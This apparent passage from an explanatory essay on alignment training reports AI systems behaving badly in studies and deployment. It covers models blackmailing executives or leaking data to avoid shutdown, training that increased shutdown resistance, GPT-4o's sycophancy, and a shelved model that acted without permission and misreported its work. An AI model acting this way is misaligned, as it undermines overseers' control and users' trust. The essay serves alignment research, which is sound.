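| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

With DPO, the same model became almost wholly supportive of abortion or almost wholly opposed to it, depending only on which answers the researchers had labelled as chosen. Preference training can change a model's stances if the answers being compared differ in stance.

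The differences between the three methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But they also ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of the gap. PPO also had a larger effect on a different starting model, raising its opposition to climate action by 0.42.

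### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, reports a similar comparison on much larger models. Engels and colleagues applied only the SFT stage to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

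Some tests posed ethical dilemmas, and others measured how often a model refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. In another, the model had to speed up a program and could cheat the timing script. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones throughout, which surprised the researchers.

Google DeepMind tested its own models, and the researchers warn against generalizing the result to other model families. Readers of the company's post suggested another possible explanation, that its reinforcement learning for safety may simply do very little. They also asked how a model with no SFT would have scored. Without that score, one can't tell how much of the result comes from SFT and how much from pre-training.

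The demonstrations may also pass on the results of earlier reinforcement learning, if a model that had been through it wrote them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a second post by the same Google DeepMind team, makes this point. It starts with the puzzle that removing bad examples from the SFT data often doesn't cure a bad habit, although it should if SFT causes the habit.

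The researchers studied two such habits in detail. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test where it worked as an office assistant. They fine-tuned the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's collection and varied only the source of the answers. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared when the answers were the collection's originals or came from either of two other companies' models.

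A small part of the data was enough to produce or remove a behavior. For blackmail, it was 540 prompts on which one of the models role-played. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and other models' answers to the rest produced blackmail, and the reverse arrangement removed it. But when the researchers deleted the 540 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, blackmail hardly fell, so something in the remaining answers also caused it, even though none of them matched the filter.

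One of the team's hypotheses is that the examples don't specify how the model should act in the test, so it falls back on what it learned in pre-training, and deleting examples can't add the missing information. Another is that the model infers a whole character from the data. The experiments don't show which hypothesis, if either, is correct. They do show that a developer who checks each demonstration and discards the bad ones may still pass on a bad habit, whereas training on answers from a better-behaved model can replace it.

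### Refusing to blackmail, with and without reasons

Anthropic faced the same problem with its Claude 4 models. In a test of "agentic misalignment", a model managing a fictional company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of later models.

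The researchers first had Claude write thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a goal and could reach it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use those means, totaling about 30 million tokens, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average rate of misconduct on three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right conduct in a situation much like the tests.

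Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's own preference model worked even less well. The researchers suspect that neither this model nor Claude had learned well how an assistant should act in such situations.

They then changed how the assistant explained itself. When generating the answers, they added an instruction to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and oppose deception, and removed it before training. In the resulting answers, the assistant still resisted temptation but gave more thought to the ethics of the choice. Training on the best set of these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and enlarging that set to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

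"Reasons" here means the explanation a user can see, because the researchers had turned off the model's hidden thinking. The first, weaker set of demonstrations also included reasons, but fewer of them. In one published example from that set, the assistant declines to sabotage a competitor and mentions its integrity.

Training on scenarios close to these tests lowered the model's scores on them but brought no comparable improvement on a separate automated assessment with different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it.

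A different kind of example generalised better. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and explains why several teams should help decide. It then suggests ways to respond faster that keep people in control. Nobody in the conversation threatens to shut the assistant down, and it has no tools to misuse.

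Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct on the original tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled those tests. The model trained on the advice also did best on the broader assessment. Advice about subjects such as a power grid made the model less likely to blackmail an executive, so it evidently learned something more general than how to respond to one kind of prompt.

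In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to more closely fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left this step out, misconduct fell only from 22% to 19%, so the advice format achieved little by itself. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution could improve its reasons, its recommendation and its general quality all at once. The experiment didn't separate these, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

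Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories describe the AI's motives as well as its actions, and most don't involve blackmail. In one experiment, training on both the documents and the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

All of these methods are supervised learning and use the same loss as any other imitation. The results are therefore evidence against relying on demonstrations that give few reasons for the conduct they show, not against imitation in general. The researchers got the best results by combining examples of good conduct with material that explains it.

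The evidence comes from a company testing its own models with data that those models largely generated. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited number of situations and that other laboratories may get different results.

### Two value systems with the same examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that demonstrations often fail to generalise as intended because they are compatible with several sets of values. They illustrate this with a dataset of conversations about cheese, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These choices are consistent with favouring affordable things, favouring American things, or just liking those cheeses.

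The difficulty doesn't shrink as the data grow. Suppose a learner weighs two explanations of a set of demonstrations $D$, affordability ($F$) and a preference for American goods ($U$). By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid U)}.$$

If both value systems predict every choice equally well, the last fraction is 1. A learner that initially considers affordability twice as likely as the alternative will still do so however many examples it sees. The two value systems disagree when the choice is between a cheap Japanese hatchback and an expensive American pick-up truck, so the learner's choice there depends entirely on the assumptions it started with. The same problem arises when many rewards explain the same behaviour.

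A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but pre-training gives it inclinations that play a similar part. Li and colleagues tried to change those inclinations by adding a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model reads synthetic documents about its "model spec", a statement of how it should behave and why. They wrote one spec that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American culture. They midtrained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

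The copies diverged in line with their specs. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by the cheese examples, so the demonstrations contributed to the effect, though they couldn't determine which value the model learned.

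A developer could also have ruled out the second explanation in the cheese case by adding one example of choosing a cheap imported cheese over an expensive American one. But the developer would have had to think of that explanation first, and complex principles allow far more explanations that nobody has considered.

The researchers next tried the method on agentic misalignment, using a spec that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were ordinary one-question conversations. In the tests, the model managed a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced and that it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

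| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without midtraining. Enough demonstrations with reasoning can apparently replace midtraining, at least on a test where near-perfect scores are this easy to reach.

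Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer ones, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that broke the rules into many detailed sub-rules. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, but explanations did more than sub-rules to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. The rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 6% to 0% and 2%, respectively, for Qwen3-32B.

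Anthropic and its fellowship programme produced this work too, but the models came from Meta and Alibaba, and the team released some of its trained versions so outsiders could test them. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found average misconduct of 12.3% in the Qwen3-32B version trained only on demonstrations and 4.3% in the midtrained version. All of this improvement came from the data-leaking test, where the rate fell from 20% to zero. On the test that could end in an employee's death, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

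### Boxed answers and harmless spiders

The Claude experiments changed many features of the training data at once. To isolate the effect of a stated reason, de la Fuente and Conmy used a much simpler behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 150 short mathematics problems whose solutions ended in a boxed answer. Then they asked it about other topics, such as gifts, food and technical problems, and counted the boxed answers.

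| First sentence of each demonstration | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None added | 10.3% |
| A statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

From examples alone, the model learned to box the answers to mathematics problems. The examples were equally consistent with the broader rule the researchers wanted, which was to box every answer. The added sentence specified that rule.

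The sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers is a weak example of a reason, because it states the policy without explaining it. The mechanism may also be simple. A model that has just written this sentence tends to box its answer, and adding the sentence to an untrained model's answer also increased boxing. This doesn't fully explain the result, since the behaviour also spread when the statement appeared at varying points in the answer. It spread even when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training loss, with a rate of 97.4%.

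De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the 62.5%, but they note that the sentence about a set of problems may lead the model to treat any question as an exercise that calls for a formatted answer. If an irrelevant sentence can produce more than half of the effect, an improvement after adding reasons in experiments of this kind doesn't prove that the model learned from their content. The true statement still did much better than any of the fillers.

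A second experiment deals more directly with values. The researchers had GPT-4.1 answer everyday questions that involve animals, then rewrite each answer to give the same advice for different reasons. For a question about whether to kill a harmless spider, one version recommends moving it outdoors because it may be able to suffer, while the other recommends this because spiders eat pests and killing them makes a mess.

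Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on new prompts, including some about shrimp and crabs, and didn't bring up animals when asked about programming. Part of this increase may reflect vocabulary, because a judge model scored the answers for concern about animals, and a model trained on thousands of sentences about suffering will write more such sentences. The test didn't measure whether the models' practical advice was better for animals.

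Stating the reasons behind an answer also helps spread traits that nobody should want in an assistant. In a third experiment, training on answers that argued explicitly for the assistant's own continued operation produced more resistance to shutdown than training on answers that recommended the same course for ordinary business reasons.

Training examples can spread a trait beyond the behaviour they show, even when they give no reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy cite a 2025 study of "emergent misalignment" in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the user had requested the flaws for teaching purposes, so how far the trait spread depended on the motive the examples implied.

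### Lost abilities and later training

Teaching values through another model's reasoning can damage a model's abilities. The midtraining team had not published tests of ability for its trained models, so de la Fuente and Conmy tested Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model answered about 70% correctly before fine-tuning and about 48% after fine-tuning on nearly 10,000 demonstrations that a Claude model had written to fit the spec. The fine-tuned model often failed to reach a final answer, but it also did worse on the questions it finished.

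Which model writes the demonstrations seems to matter more than their subject. In the animal experiment, rewrites by GPT-4.1 or a Claude model reduced GPQA scores much more than rewrites by the student itself or by a larger Qwen model. However, the student's own rewrites taught the trait less strongly.

The researchers largely avoided this trade-off by mixing in about 3,000 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to unrelated prompts, which made up 23% of the training examples.

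| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA score | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's demonstrations | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's demonstrations mixed with Qwen's own answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's demonstrations first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, but the direction of the effect is clear. Harmless answers preserved the student model's abilities when they were mixed in from the start, but the same answers removed its good conduct when they came later. Similar answers from a Claude model didn't restore the GPQA score at all, which suggests that the student model needs practice in its own way of reasoning.

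To test how well midtraining protects against this erosion, De la Fuente and Conmy took the two released versions of Qwen3-32B, with and without midtraining, and continued SFT on generic prompts with the model's own answers. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement in its conduct, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. If training had reduced misconduct from 44% to 4%, these losses would bring it back up to about 39% and 20%, respectively. They tested each version only once, so they treat the difference as a strong indication and not a precise estimate.

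Kutasov and colleagues report more durable benefits from their constitution documents. These benefits survived reinforcement learning and even grew, but the reinforcement-learning tasks they chose reward harmless behaviour, which would be expected to reinforce the earlier lesson. The Qwen models lost the benefits of their earlier training during later training that had nothing to do with conduct. Fine-tuning an assistant on a customer's routine documents is similarly unrelated to conduct, so a developer who does this would have to test the assistant's conduct again afterwards.

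## Evidence from user trials and deployed assistants

Testing an assistant's answers, or its conduct, doesn't show how they affect the person using it. A randomised trial of medical advice provides evidence that people can receive correct information and still make the wrong decision. People can also like an answer that does them no good, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days is evidence of this.

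### Medical knowledge that users couldn't get at

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Each participant had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E.

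The study had 1,298 participants, all based in the UK, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used internet search engines, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, or relied on their own judgment.

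The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action about 56% of the time, as Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports. Participants who used the models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either task.

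Putting a person between the scenario and the model lowered accuracy by about 60 points for identifying the condition but only about 12 for choosing the action. When given the whole scenario directly, the models were highly accurate at diagnosis but got the action wrong more than four times in ten, so they had less accuracy to lose on the action.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems in the conversations between participants and chatbots. Participants often didn't know which details to give the model. Slight changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers. The models often mixed good recommendations with bad ones, which participants struggled to tell apart.

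Some invented numbers show how such failures can swamp a model's accuracy. Suppose a user mentions the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the model then gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the user picks it out from the other suggestions 60% of the time. If all three have to go well, the user ends up with the right answer in

$$0.6 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.34$$

of cases. A perfectly accurate model would raise this only to 0.36. A model that asked good questions, so that the decisive symptom came up 90% of the time, would raise it to 0.51 with no gain in medical knowledge at all.

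The direct test couldn't have measured how well a model asks for missing information, because it gave the model the full scenario. A model that always answers immediately can score as well on such a test as one that knows which symptom to ask about. Demonstrations can have the same gap. If a developer fine-tunes a model on complete case descriptions paired with correct diagnoses, none of the examples shows how to get those details from a worried person who writes one line.

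The participants weren't ill, which makes the result harder to apply to patients. Someone with a real headache has more reason to take care over the conversation, and can answer questions about the pain that a written scenario doesn't cover. But a doctor had already written down the facts for the participants, an advantage that patients lack. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. Testing that would take another trial with people, because these models already scored 95% on the conditions, so a higher score on a medical examination would be poor evidence. A result no better than the control group's also doesn't mean the models were useless, because search engines are helpful too. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion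 that none of the models was ready for direct patient care.

Bean and colleagues compared people who used models with people who didn't, and did not compare training methods. GPT-4o was trained with reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so the trial can't show that imitation caused the failure or that preference training fixes it. It does show that a model can answer a complete question correctly and still fail to help the people using it.

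### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

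A reply can do harm without saying anything false. For example, a user who complains about her sister could get an accurate reply that makes the quarrel worse, and an accuracy check would not detect the problem.

According to the longer post, OpenAI trained such updates with SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. The reward signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's Model Spec and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and included fresher data.

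Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it individually. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's posts give no weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal puts a balanced reply one point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the balanced reply 0.6 points ahead, so a test of that change alone would still show it scoring higher. All three together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards it.

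OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, as did an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's required pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

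The A/B test was also a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in these tests, among other things, as well as users' choices between two answers. The update had made clicks part of the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved, so the good result partly measured what the model had been trained to do. In OpenAI's account, only the testers provided a different kind of judgment.

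OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users and said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

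Not all users approved of the update. User feedback after the full release was among the signals that led OpenAI to act, so the wider public may have liked the update less than the test group had. The update was a mistake, but it is less certain that it harmed users. Neither post gives figures for the tests or measures how the answers affected users. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run a trial like the Oxford one, assigning some people to the sycophantic version and others to the older model, then comparing what they decided afterwards.

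The episode shows that people's tendency to reward agreement, already visible in paid raters' choices, can affect a released product despite a large developer's checks. OpenAI attributed the fault mainly to the reward signals, not the demonstrations. Training a model to maximise approval rather than to copy good answers exposes a developer to a failure that copying alone would not have amplified.

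### Why choices are incomplete evidence of values

OpenAI treated the update as a measurement failure in which it misread users' feedback. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is more fundamental. They reject what they call the preferentist approach, which equates human values with preferences and alignment with satisfying them.

Most preference training assumes that people choose what is better for them, with some random error. The Bradley-Terry formula is one version of this assumption. A more general version multiplies the difference in value between two answers by a number $\kappa \geq 0$, which measures how reliably people choose the better answer. When $\kappa = 0$, they choose at random.

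The formula can account for carelessness but not for people being misled. Lowering $\kappa$ moves the odds towards even but never past even. If 60% of users pick the false reassurance about ibuprofen over the answer that asks about their tablets, then under the formula this can only mean that they value the reassurance more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that real errors are often systematic. For instance, people react to how a question is framed and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. The researchers suggest modelling such errors as the sensible use of limited time and attention. A system that did so would put more weight on choices people made after longer thought.

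A second difficulty is that people sometimes haven't formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly cheaper flat in one country would settle the choice, and it might not. A reward model gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or rate them equal. It can't represent a choice the person has yet to make, and an assistant trained on its scores may steer people towards one country as though they had already decided.

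Even a clear preference only ranks two options, without giving the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people first evaluate options by separate standards, such as honesty or health, then weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then choose. A system that learns only from the final choices will struggle to predict new kinds of choices. This fits Anthropic's experience that examples taught conduct better when they included fuller reasons, though in that case the learner was a model and the reasons were its developer's.

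Preferences also change, and an assistant can be one of the causes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish changes due to learning from those due to drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to bad circumstances. A system that aims to satisfy people's current wants has an incentive to make them want things that are easy to supply. *Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) treats preferences as partly constructed through interaction. It argues that whether a system satisfies expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people's agency or gets their compliance by shaping their wants. If months of flattery taught users to expect it, their approval would rise, and the rise would count as progress in training.

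Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from these premises that an assistant needs some basis other than preferences for choosing which preferences to act on. They propose the standards that go with its role. A tool for a narrow job can still learn a single reward, because people are usually willing to trade off cost against quality when they buy groceries, or correctness against length in their mathematics homework. A general assistant should instead follow an ideal of good assistance. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants and leave hard choices to the user while keeping them well informed. It would also let people's values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help them hurt others.

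OpenAI's labelers ranked answers for InstructGPT by how well each met instructions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, not by which they would have liked to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think RLHF teaches a model a standard, with people's judgments as the data, and is wrongly described, as it usually is, as alignment with preferences. On that reading, the GPT-4o update went wrong when clicks, which do record what users like, diluted judgments of whether an answer was good.

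### The case for preferences, better elicited

Someone who defends using preferences as the standard can accept nearly all of these observations and still reject the conclusion. The user who picks the false reassurance wants to relieve their knee pain safely, and would pick differently after briefly talking to a pharmacist. On this view, the remedy is to find out what people would choose if they were better informed. Judging the first choice a mistake requires no outside standard, because the better-informed user would agree.

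A defender of preferences as the target can add that someone has to write any alternative standard, and at present that is usually the company selling the assistant. OpenAI, for example, judged its own update against the Model Spec, which it wrote. Carefully measured preferences at least come from the people the assistant is for, which makes them the least arbitrary target available. And if the public is to approve the standards for a role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, then those standards also rest on preferences about how assistants should behave.

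Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think relying on informed preferences works when a person lacks facts or hasn't thought enough, but fails when the person's values change. Someone who takes up a new way of life may want different things afterwards without having been wrong before, and more information won't settle whether an assistant should serve the earlier wants or the later ones. If an oppressive or addictive environment produced the later wants, serving them may be a disservice to the person. A developer who sets those wants aside needs some view, beyond the preferences themselves, about which changes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to decide this.

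They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, with different standards for different systems. This answers the charge of arbitrariness only if the negotiation takes place, and until it does, the defender has a point about companies.

In practice the two sides would often ask people different questions but train on the answers in the same way. One asks "Which answer would you want if you knew more?" and the other asks "Which answer would a good assistant give?" Both lead to the same reply to the ibuprofen question. OpenAI drew on both ideas in its fixes after April 2025. Weighting long-term satisfaction is a better way to elicit preferences, while testing for sycophancy because the Model Spec discourages it applies a standard. The sycophancy tests cover a case that weighting satisfaction can miss, because an assistant that made people dependent on its praise might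 keep them satisfied for years.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. Their strongest point is the criticism that a record of choices can't show whether those choices were good. Their own proposal is less tested, since nobody has shown that people agree more about what a good assistant would do than about which answers they like.

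### Staying within granted authority

Assistants increasingly run programs, send messages or change files for their users. Besides giving good answers, they should therefore take only the actions they have permission to take.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with less human help. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes two faults found in internal tests. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done.

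OpenAI confirmed its decision to scrap the model's release. In the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is quoted as saying that the model had improved in other respects, such as "model laziness", but fell short on staying within its scope and authorization and on how it told users about its work. Although Jain did not say so in the statement, the improvement and the shortcomings may be related, since a model that gives up less easily may also be less inclined to stop and ask.

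Suppose an assistant with access to a user's pharmacy account answers the ibuprofen question correctly, then cancels the user's repeat prescription for a water tablet without authorisation to make the combination safer. Checking the answer would not reveal this fault, since every sentence in it may be true. The user's rating would not reveal it either, since the user sees only a reassuring message and may give it a thumbs-up.

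Inaccurate reporting makes the problem worse, because people can't disapprove of an action they don't know about. If the assistant mentions the cancellation, the user can object and the objection can enter the training data. If it doesn't, the reward for the conversation may be as high as if the assistant had kept to its task. A developer who wants to penalise overreach therefore has to compare the record of what the model did with what the user had allowed.

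An action also doesn't show whether the user permitted it. The same cancellation is proper only if the patient has asked for it. To teach this difference, by example or by reward, the developer has to include what each user permitted, along with cases where the assistant should stop and ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of a role suits this better than a ranking of results, since part of any assistant's job is knowing which decisions belong to someone else.

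The Astra decision is not evidence against imitation learning, because OpenAI also trains models of this kind extensively with reinforcement learning on many signals. The public accounts of its tests don't compare the model with a version trained only to copy demonstrations, which might have overstepped more or less often. The case shows that a demand remained unmet after all that training, in a model that OpenAI had expected to release within weeks.
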